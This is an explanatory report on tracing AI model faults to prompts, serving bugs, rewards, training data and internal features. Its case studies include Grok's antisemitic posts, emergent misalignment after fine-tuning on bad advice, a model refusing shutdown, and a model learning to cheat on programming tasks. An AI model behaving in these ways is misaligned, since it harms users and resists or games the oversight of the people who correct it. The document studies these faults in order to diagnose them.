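On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for an answer that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The change was a tradeoff that users disliked, not a bug. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

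On 26 March, a bug appeared in how Claude Code handled sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. Claude Code was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

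The third change, in force from 16 to 20 April, was the instruction to keep answers short. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the weights had not changed. Anthropic's account supports this, since customers who used the same weights directly through the API, with a different product around them, were unaffected. The effect of the length instruction was harder to separate from that of a model change, because Anthropic had shipped the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic's engineers tested the prompt with and without the instruction on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The 3% drop on one evaluation appeared with both models, so it came from the instruction rather than the new weights.

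As in 2025, the usual checks missed the faults. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline from the length instruction. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests, and finding its cause took over a week. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One was internal, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact build that customers have. When the engineers later ran Anthropic's automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

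Some outsiders measured the decline too. InfoQ describes an audit of 6,852 session files in which Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit before researching. This fits Anthropic's explanation but doesn't show how much each change contributed. A test with fixed settings can miss a change in the defaults. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes a public tracker that asks a Claude model the same 78 questions every day at a set effort level, and points out that it would not detect a change in the default effort level.

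### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The method that exposed the length instruction is called prompt ablation. The tester runs a set of tasks with the full prompt $P$, removes one line $\ell_i$, and runs the tasks again. The line's effect is the difference in the success rate $S$,

$$\Delta_i = S(P) - S(P \setminus \ell_i),$$

so a negative value means that the model does better without the line. A prompt with 20 lines takes 21 sets of runs and no training.

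Ablation can miss a harmful line when lines overlap. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still has its effect. Anthropic says the length instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. A tester can remove lines in pairs, but 20 lines make 190 pairs. The risk of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of lines tested. If the risk is 5% per line, it reaches 64% for 20 harmless lines, so a tester should retest any suspect line on new tasks. Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks its 3% figure is based on, or whether it means percentage points. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two results are not fully independent if they came from the same tasks.

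xAI, which develops the Grok models, used ablation on a much more visible failure. On 8 July 2025, its chatbot on the social network X posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software upstream of the bot had added a set of outdated instructions to its input. The update was active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

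xAI's engineers ran ablations and blamed three of the added lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. A copy of the statement on a web page called *groks instructies* lists 11 added instructions in all. According to this copy, xAI deleted the whole set and then checked the repair by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the replies.

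xAI published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. The company also called the cause independent of the underlying language model. This is fair as a description of what had changed that night, but a differently trained model might have received the same 11 instructions and still declined to praise Hitler. Ablation finds the line that sets off a behaviour, while the model's readiness to behave that way comes from training.

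### Small trial releases

Developers can also test a change on a small share of real users before everyone gets it, which is called a canary release. If software assigns users to the old and new versions at random, both groups bring similar tasks at the same time of day, which a comparison of this week with last week can't guarantee. A canary release also tests the change on the production servers and with any unusual setups customers have.

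The formula for test tasks also applies here. If users normally give 2% of answers a thumbs-down and a fault raises this to 2.2%, the developer needs about 81,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and more if many users never rate anything. A trial can also miss a fault if it doesn't reproduce the conditions that trigger it. A trial that lasted less than an hour couldn't have caught Claude Code's deletion bug, which only affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's search failure depended on batch size, which can vary with traffic, so it might not have appeared on a lightly used trial server.

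Anthropic was already using small trial groups in 2025, but they did not catch the three infrastructure bugs. After the Claude Code problems, it promised a more gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable, with a longer observation period before expanding it.

### What two sets of incidents can show

Before running any tests, a responder would like to know how often such failures come from the serving stack rather than the weights. Two recent collections of incidents are relevant, but neither can provide that rate.

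*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that serves language models. Engineers assigned each incident to one of four categories. In a second round of labelling, which covered 31 incidents, the labels agreed in about 90% of cases. Failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, made up 60% of incidents, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16% and operations 4%. The largest groups of engine failures were timeouts (40%) and exhausted resources (29%).

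Most of these failures were easy to notice. In 74% of the incidents the service returned a general server error, and only about five of the 156 involved invalid output from a misconfigured model. Monitors detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, but that is weak evidence of how well they would detect fluent, wrong answers. The sample covers one company's platform for three months and leaves out lower-severity incidents, which might well include slight declines in quality. When an incident had several causes, the engineers counted the one that came first in its summary, so the shares depend partly on how someone wrote the summary.

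Paul and Nandy studied systems with at least two interacting AI components, such as a document retriever and a language model. They took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. Two researchers classified each incident by the component boundary where it started. Retrieval accounted for 25% of the incidents, generation for 21%, tools for 19%, the software that coordinates the components for 19%, and integration problems such as mismatched data formats for 16%.

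In 51% of these incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while its health checks passed. Such silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Both figures for silent failures may be too low, because the sample excludes failures that nobody noticed or whose root cause nobody documented. The open-source cases lean towards two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the company reports come from a small number of organisations. The percentages therefore describe documented incidents and are not rates for AI systems in general.

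The collections differ largely because they had different criteria for including cases. Microsoft's severity ratings favour outages, while Paul and Nandy included only cases with several AI components. Neither team separated out faults that training had introduced into the weights, so a low count of such faults in either dataset would not justify skipping the comparison of old and new weights.

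## Tracing a learned behaviour to rewards and training data

When a fault appears with the new weights and disappears with the old ones, as the airline's false promises did, the responder has to find out what in training caused it. There may be a dozen reward signals and hundreds of thousands of training examples to check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in detail how the company investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, a mostly harmless habit.

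### A reward for goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentioned such creatures even more often.

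This time the company looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for the one called "Nerdy" asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses, for Nerdy and then for everything else, gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78,$$

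so Nerdy mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of the rest of ChatGPT.

That is only a correlation, and it has explanations that don't involve training. The model is prompted to be whimsical, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may well ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions had increased from one model version to the next.

To examine the rewards, the engineers used Codex to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creatures higher. Because both responses came from the same task, the difference could not be explained by some tasks being more likely to produce goblins. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the word, since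 a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same response again would separate the effect of the word from that of the other playfulness without any training, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

OpenAI had applied this reward only in Nerdy conversations, so it could not directly explain goblins elsewhere. The engineers counted goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both counts rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy conversations to others. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and something else that changed during the run could have raised both counts.

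Reuse of the model's own output probably helped the habit spread. When a developer uses responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the next model is trained to imitate them, including any mentions of goblins that earned a high reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The search shows that these examples were in the training data, but not how much they influenced GPT-5.5.

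### The repair, and the test that is missing

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. This served as a causal test, showing that the Nerdy setting had been triggering many of the mentions, but it did not show what in training had caused the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words.

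GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It launched without a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI contained the problem in Codex with a written instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant.

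To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same checkpoint twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often the two resulting models mention goblins. It has not published such a comparison. Because its repair changed both the reward and the data, we could not tell which change mattered more even if the next model stopped mentioning goblins. The reward audit is still good circumstantial evidence, since it found an incentive for the behaviour that appeared.

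The investigation was also easier than most because a program can count a rare word. GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI blamed on changes to the model's rewards, had no comparable word to count.

### Influence functions

Most data attribution methods link an output to particular training examples by trying to estimate how the output would change if the model were trained on all the data except a given example. Measuring this directly for every example in a dataset of 400,000 would take 400,000 extra training runs.

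Influence functions, an idea from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the result from one trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The derivation begins with weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ training examples. Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra importance $\epsilon$:

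$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^\star) = 0.$$

Solving for the change in the weights and applying the chain rule gives the influence of $z_m$ on any quantity $f$ that depends on the weights:

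$$I_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

- $f$ is the behaviour to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability that the assistant promises a refund. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta f$, contains the change in $f$ for a small change in each weight.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^\star)$ is the direction in which the loss on the training example rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
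- $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how steeply that loss rises when the weights move away from the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements in steep directions, which would spoil the model's fit to the other examples, and enlarges movements in flat ones.

Suppose a model has two weights. Let the gradient of $f$ be $(1, 1)$, the gradient of the training example's loss be $(-1, -1)$, and $H$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1. The influence is $1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1$, nearly all of it from the second weight. Without the Hessian, the two weights would contribute equally. Adding another copy of the example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, so $f$ would rise by about $10.1/N$, and removing the example would lower it by the same amount.

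### Making the formula affordable

For 52 billion weights, $H$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. EK-FAC replaces each layer's part of the matrix with a combination of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the two small matrices have $10^8$ entries each, compared with $10^{16}$ for the part they replace. They applied EK-FAC only to the type of layer that holds most of the weights.

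The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, which developers of large models don't normally achieve. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a related matrix that always has an inverse. With this matrix, the score estimates what would happen if the developer nudged the finished weights to fit the example while keeping both the weights and the model's outputs close to where they were. Training from scratch without the example could have a different effect. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against such nudges on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC did about as well as an older method that was orders of magnitude slower. They did not check the scores against retraining, partly because it would have cost too much.

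Even when the Hessian takes little compute, tracing an output to training data requires computing a gradient for every candidate example. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and searching separately for each output would repeat that cost. To reduce it, they tried using a keyword search to choose 10,000 candidates per output, and scanning at least 10 million text sequences for many outputs at once.

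Keyword search misses text that is related in meaning but uses different words, and such text mattered most in the largest model. In one output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences only shared words with that output, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a passage of science fiction about a lonely computer called Hal.

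Researchers have since varied most parts of this method. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes training one copy of the model slightly towards the output in question and another slightly away from it, then ranking training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows $f$ to be any smooth measure of a behaviour, which suits a responder who wants to explain a trait rather than a particular answer.

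### Searching the training data for matching text

Searching for the model's words in its training data takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a single machine without graphics processors.

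The tool is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For each word in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that starts there and also occurs in the data. This takes one lookup, to find where the answer from that word onward would fall in the index. The longest match is always next to that place, just as the dictionary words that share the most opening letters with a misspelling are next to where the misspelling would go.

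Most of these matches are trivial, so the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest product, which tend to be long and unusual. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their words match the whole conversation. In tests on 98 conversations, a judge model rated the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five. A relevant document may not have influenced the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output.

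OLMoTrace looks for exact matches, and independent studies show that this limits what it can trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because every new name interrupts the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same technique to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself.

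A search for the airline assistant's sentence "you will receive a full refund" would presumably return thousands of customer-service pages, and possibly none of them would be related to the fault.

### Retraining without the suspected data

The strongest test of a suspected cause is to train again without it and keep everything else the same. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for a fault that nobody had planted. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights goes through a post-training stage called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This stage uses 378,341 pairs of responses and trains the model to make the accepted response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model almost always refused a certain kind of request before DPO, but gave harmful answers in 7.6% of trials with such requests afterwards.

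Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by using activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Let $\bar a(r)$ be the average activations of the model from before DPO as it reads a response $r$. They computed a direction for each pair $d$, and one for the fault, from the answers of the model before and after DPO:

$$v_d = \bar a(r_d^{\text{accepted}}) - \bar a(r_d^{\text{rejected}}), \qquad v_{\text{fault}} = \bar a(r^{\text{after}}) - \bar a(r^{\text{before}}).$$

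A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between $v_d$ and $v_{\text{fault}}$, with $v_{\text{fault}}$ averaged over 150 prompts. The score is close to 1 if the pair pushed the model in the direction it actually changed. Two other methods ranked the pairs for comparison. One used gradients but left out the Hessian, and the other used a judge model to rate how toxic each response was. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

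They then removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards.

| Pairs removed | Chosen at random | By activations | By gradients | By judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

All three rankings beat random removal at every size, which is good evidence that they found pairs that contributed to the fault. It is less clear which ranking is best, because a difference of one point between two methods may well be noise. The values in the random column range from 6.7 to 8.2 for no obvious reason, and the published error margins cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs.

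In many of the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which explained the fault. Twenty language models had written the responses and GPT-4o had graded them, so no person had chosen the labels. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the labels on the top 30,000 pairs, the rate of harmful answers fell to 1.7%. But swapping the labels on 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 5.0%, and both swaps reduced the model's score on a maths benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%. Part of the drop in harmful answers therefore came from disturbing the training in general. Removing everything written by the four models most over-represented among the suspect pairs lowered the rate the most, to 1.2%.

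### Why developers can't retrain for every suspect

The removals in the table took 12 training runs. Xiao and Aranguri could do them because DPO is a short final stage, the model is small, and OLMo's developer publishes the data and the checkpoint from before DPO. The study covers a single fault in one model family because the other major open-weight models do not come with these materials. Testing a pretraining document this way would mean repeating pretraining.

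Random variation between runs adds to the expense. Suppose the failure rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A developer would need about three runs with the suspect data and three without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in the failure rate. Detecting a one-point fall with the same probability would take about 63 of each.

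If a single example caused the fault, a developer could find it in fewer runs by removing half the data, checking which half contained the example, and halving again. For 378,341 pairs this would take 19 runs. The method fails when several examples could each cause the fault alone, because some of them remain whichever half the developer removes.

Reward signals are easier to test because there are fewer of them. Retraining without one measures its total effect, including how it changes the responses that the model writes during training and later learns from. The airline's supplier nearly ran this test when it retrained with less weight on the customer-ratings signal. If nothing else changed between the March and April versions, the improvement shows that the signal was a cause.

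Attribution can narrow down the candidates in reinforcement learning too. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies it to PPO, a common training algorithm. The method filters the model's responses by scoring whether each would push the weights in the same direction as a set of good examples. It is meant to make training faster and better, but a responder could use similar scores to look for the responses that caused a fault. This only works if the developer saved the responses and their rewards, which a training run can easily discard.

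### Scores that fail to predict retraining

Because retraining is so expensive, it matters how well the cheaper scores predict its results. A common check is the linear datamodeling score. The tester trains models on many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_k$ of the data. For each subset, the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of its examples add up to a prediction of the model's output, and the tester compares the predictions with the real outputs:

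$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation of } \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i \text{ with } f(\theta_{S_j}), \quad j = 1, \dots, k.$$

A value of 1 means the scores put the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means they don't help predict the order. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this measure from retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks known supporting documents first. A method could pass a retrieval test and still be bad at predicting the results of retraining, because removing a document that contains a fact changes little if a thousand others contain it too.

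Influence functions have a mixed record on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations on grammar and factual knowledge by retraining GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with controlled differences in the data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property under study. How many were relevant, and in what way, depended on the setting. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

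These methods may still help a responder, who arguably needs a useful shortlist more than an accurate score for every example. The DPO experiment partly supports this. Removing the top 3,000 pairs in the gradient ranking, less than 1% of the data, halved the rate of harmful answers, although removing 30,000 worked much less well. A responder can reasonably use attribution to choose what to test, but a ranking alone isn't enough evidence to announce a cause.

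A shortlist of suspect training examples made with a smaller model may not carry over to the model that failed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad material, such as subtly harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations as well. It reports that some harmful examples cause more of this misbehaviour than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model.

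*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports their claim. A developer in a dispute over whose data caused a failure has a motive to do this. Developers could reduce this risk by committing to a method before seeing its results, or by publishing the rankings from every method they tried.

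### Behaviours with many weak causes

Often no single training example is responsible for a behaviour. For the outputs Grosse and colleagues examined in a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of the sequences they scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, and the rest was spread thinly over the other 99%. In the 52-billion-weight model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight outputs they plotted had a sequence that scored above 1.

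These scores are changes in the logarithm of the answer's probability, so an example with a score of 0.1 makes the answer about 10.5% more likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in two requires a total score of $\ln(500{,}000) \approx 13.1$. If the effects add up, that takes about 131 examples at 0.1 each, and removing any one would make hardly any difference.

In practice, developers can look for what the examples have in common. In the DPO experiment, removing the output of four source models worked better than removing any selection of individual pairs. OpenAI traced many separate mentions of goblins to a shared reward. After identifying such a group, a developer still has to remove its effect from the weights, which may require another round of training.

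Sometimes the documents linked to a behaviour share only a theme. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced emergent misalignment to documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. The models' developers had not disclosed their pretraining data, so the search used a public corpus instead. It could identify the kind of text that may have been responsible, but not the documents the models had learned from.

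### Traits hidden in data that look harmless

In the cases so far, the data behind a fault contained a visible sign of it, either the creature words or a harmful response with the wrong label. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case with no visible sign, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they gave a "teacher" model a trait through its prompt, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes showed a preference for them too. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Gemma 3 4B.

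Some algebra shows how this is possible when the student starts from nearly the same weights as the teacher. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs, on the number sequences, with respect to its weights. The student's outputs differ from the teacher's by about $J\delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, and

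$$\delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \delta) = \eta \,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any topic never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. The student may therefore pick up the teacher's other habits too. The inequality doesn't guarantee this, which fits the finding that students inherit the trait only sometimes. Prompting a teacher doesn't change its weights, so the argument applies to a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt only if the prompt acts much like a small change to those weights.

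The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only an adapter. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights have much less to worry about. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so whether LoRA explains the effect in the OpenAI models remains an open question.

This possibility matters to a responder whenever one model is trained on another's output. A text search for "cat" would find nothing, and a person or judge model reading the numbers would see no reason to remove them. The lineage record is more useful, because it shows which model wrote the data and under what prompt. To test whether the cat prompt caused the trait, the developer can have the same teacher write the numbers again without it and train a fresh copy of the student on the new set. If this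 student shows as strong a preference for cats as the first, the trait came from somewhere else.

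## Finding what changed inside the network

The student model's preference for cats was not visible in its training data, but it must be in the weights, because nothing else about the model changed. The same goes for the airline assistant's false promises. A responder who has both the good and the bad version of a model can look for the fault inside the network by comparing what the two versions compute.

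Researchers learn more about what changed inside a network by comparing the old and new versions' activations than by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. The subtraction rarely explains the change, because a person can't interpret a single weight.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, a layer passes on a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them, and we can treat the list as a point $h$ in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers, such as "raise the 12th a little and lower the 300th a lot". Many properties of text correspond roughly to a direction. To find a direction for rudeness, a researcher can run rude and polite replies through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract the polite average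 from the rude one.

The dot product of $h$ with a direction $v$ of length 1 measures how strongly the property is present. If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activations $(3, 4)$ give $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$, while $(4, -3)$ give 0. A probe is a small classifier that makes this measurement, and a developer can use one as a monitor that raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. Researchers can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. If adding the rudeness direction makes the replies ruder, the direction helps cause rudeness rather than merely accompanying it.

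A property that the network represents in this way is a feature. Networks seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and each activation plays a part in many features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to untangle them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

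The list $z$ has one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat h$ is mostly a sum of the few active directions, each multiplied by its entry in $z$. Training brings $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping few features active. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

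These labels can mislead. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Explanations of the features could still score well in an automatic test. Steering is better evidence than a convincing label because it shows whether the feature affects what the model does.

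### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two versions of a model. In the simplest form, a researcher runs the same text through both versions, applies one SAE to both sets of activations, and lists the features that became more active.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this comparison to find out what causes emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice in one field, such as health or car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

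1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran 44 prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour through the original and the fine-tuned models, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
3. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original model with each one.
4. They kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and read the texts that activated them.

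The strongest of the ten responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that use role-play to get round a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, while turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

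They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the villainous ones, because villains are more likely to give such advice. This also strengthened the villains' other habits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector $b$ to the activations. If $b = \alpha v$ for a persona direction $v$, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering, which would explain why steering in the opposite direction undoes it.

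The toxic persona explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce more factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviours seen in any fine-tuned model. The general finding has still held outside OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* describes the same kind of comparison on four open-weight models, in which steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misbehaviour.

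A little more training also repaired the model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the copy trained on insecure code on secure code, and after 35 steps only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. At four examples per step, that is 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In a broader set of tests, some misbehaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

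### Faults that nobody has noticed yet

The toxic persona feature also became more active before the behavioural test detected misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the model began to misbehave at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

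But these researchers knew which fault they were looking for and had prompts that reliably produced it. To test whether they could find the relevant features without those prompts, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person can read 100 descriptions in an afternoon, but they would still need prompts that show a particular fault to find out which of these features causes it.

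The airline's supplier could use the 200 refund questions as such prompts, running them through the February and March versions. But a new release involves far more training than 6,000 examples of bad advice, so many more features would change, most of them for legitimate reasons. The release may also contain features that an SAE trained on the old version cannot represent.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this last problem by learning one set of features from both versions at once. It works like this.

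1. The researcher runs the same text $x$ through both versions and saves the activations at the same layer, $h^{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{new}}(x)$.
2. A single encoder reads both and produces one list of strengths, with an entry $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$.
3. Each feature has two directions, $d_j^{\text{old}}$ and $d_j^{\text{new}}$. The crosscoder adds up the active features' directions, multiplied by their strengths, to reconstruct each version's activations.
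4. Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active.
5. The researcher compares the lengths of each feature's two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert)}\right).$$

A value near 0.5 means both versions use the feature about equally. A value of 1 means the old version's direction has shrunk to zero, so the feature looks new.

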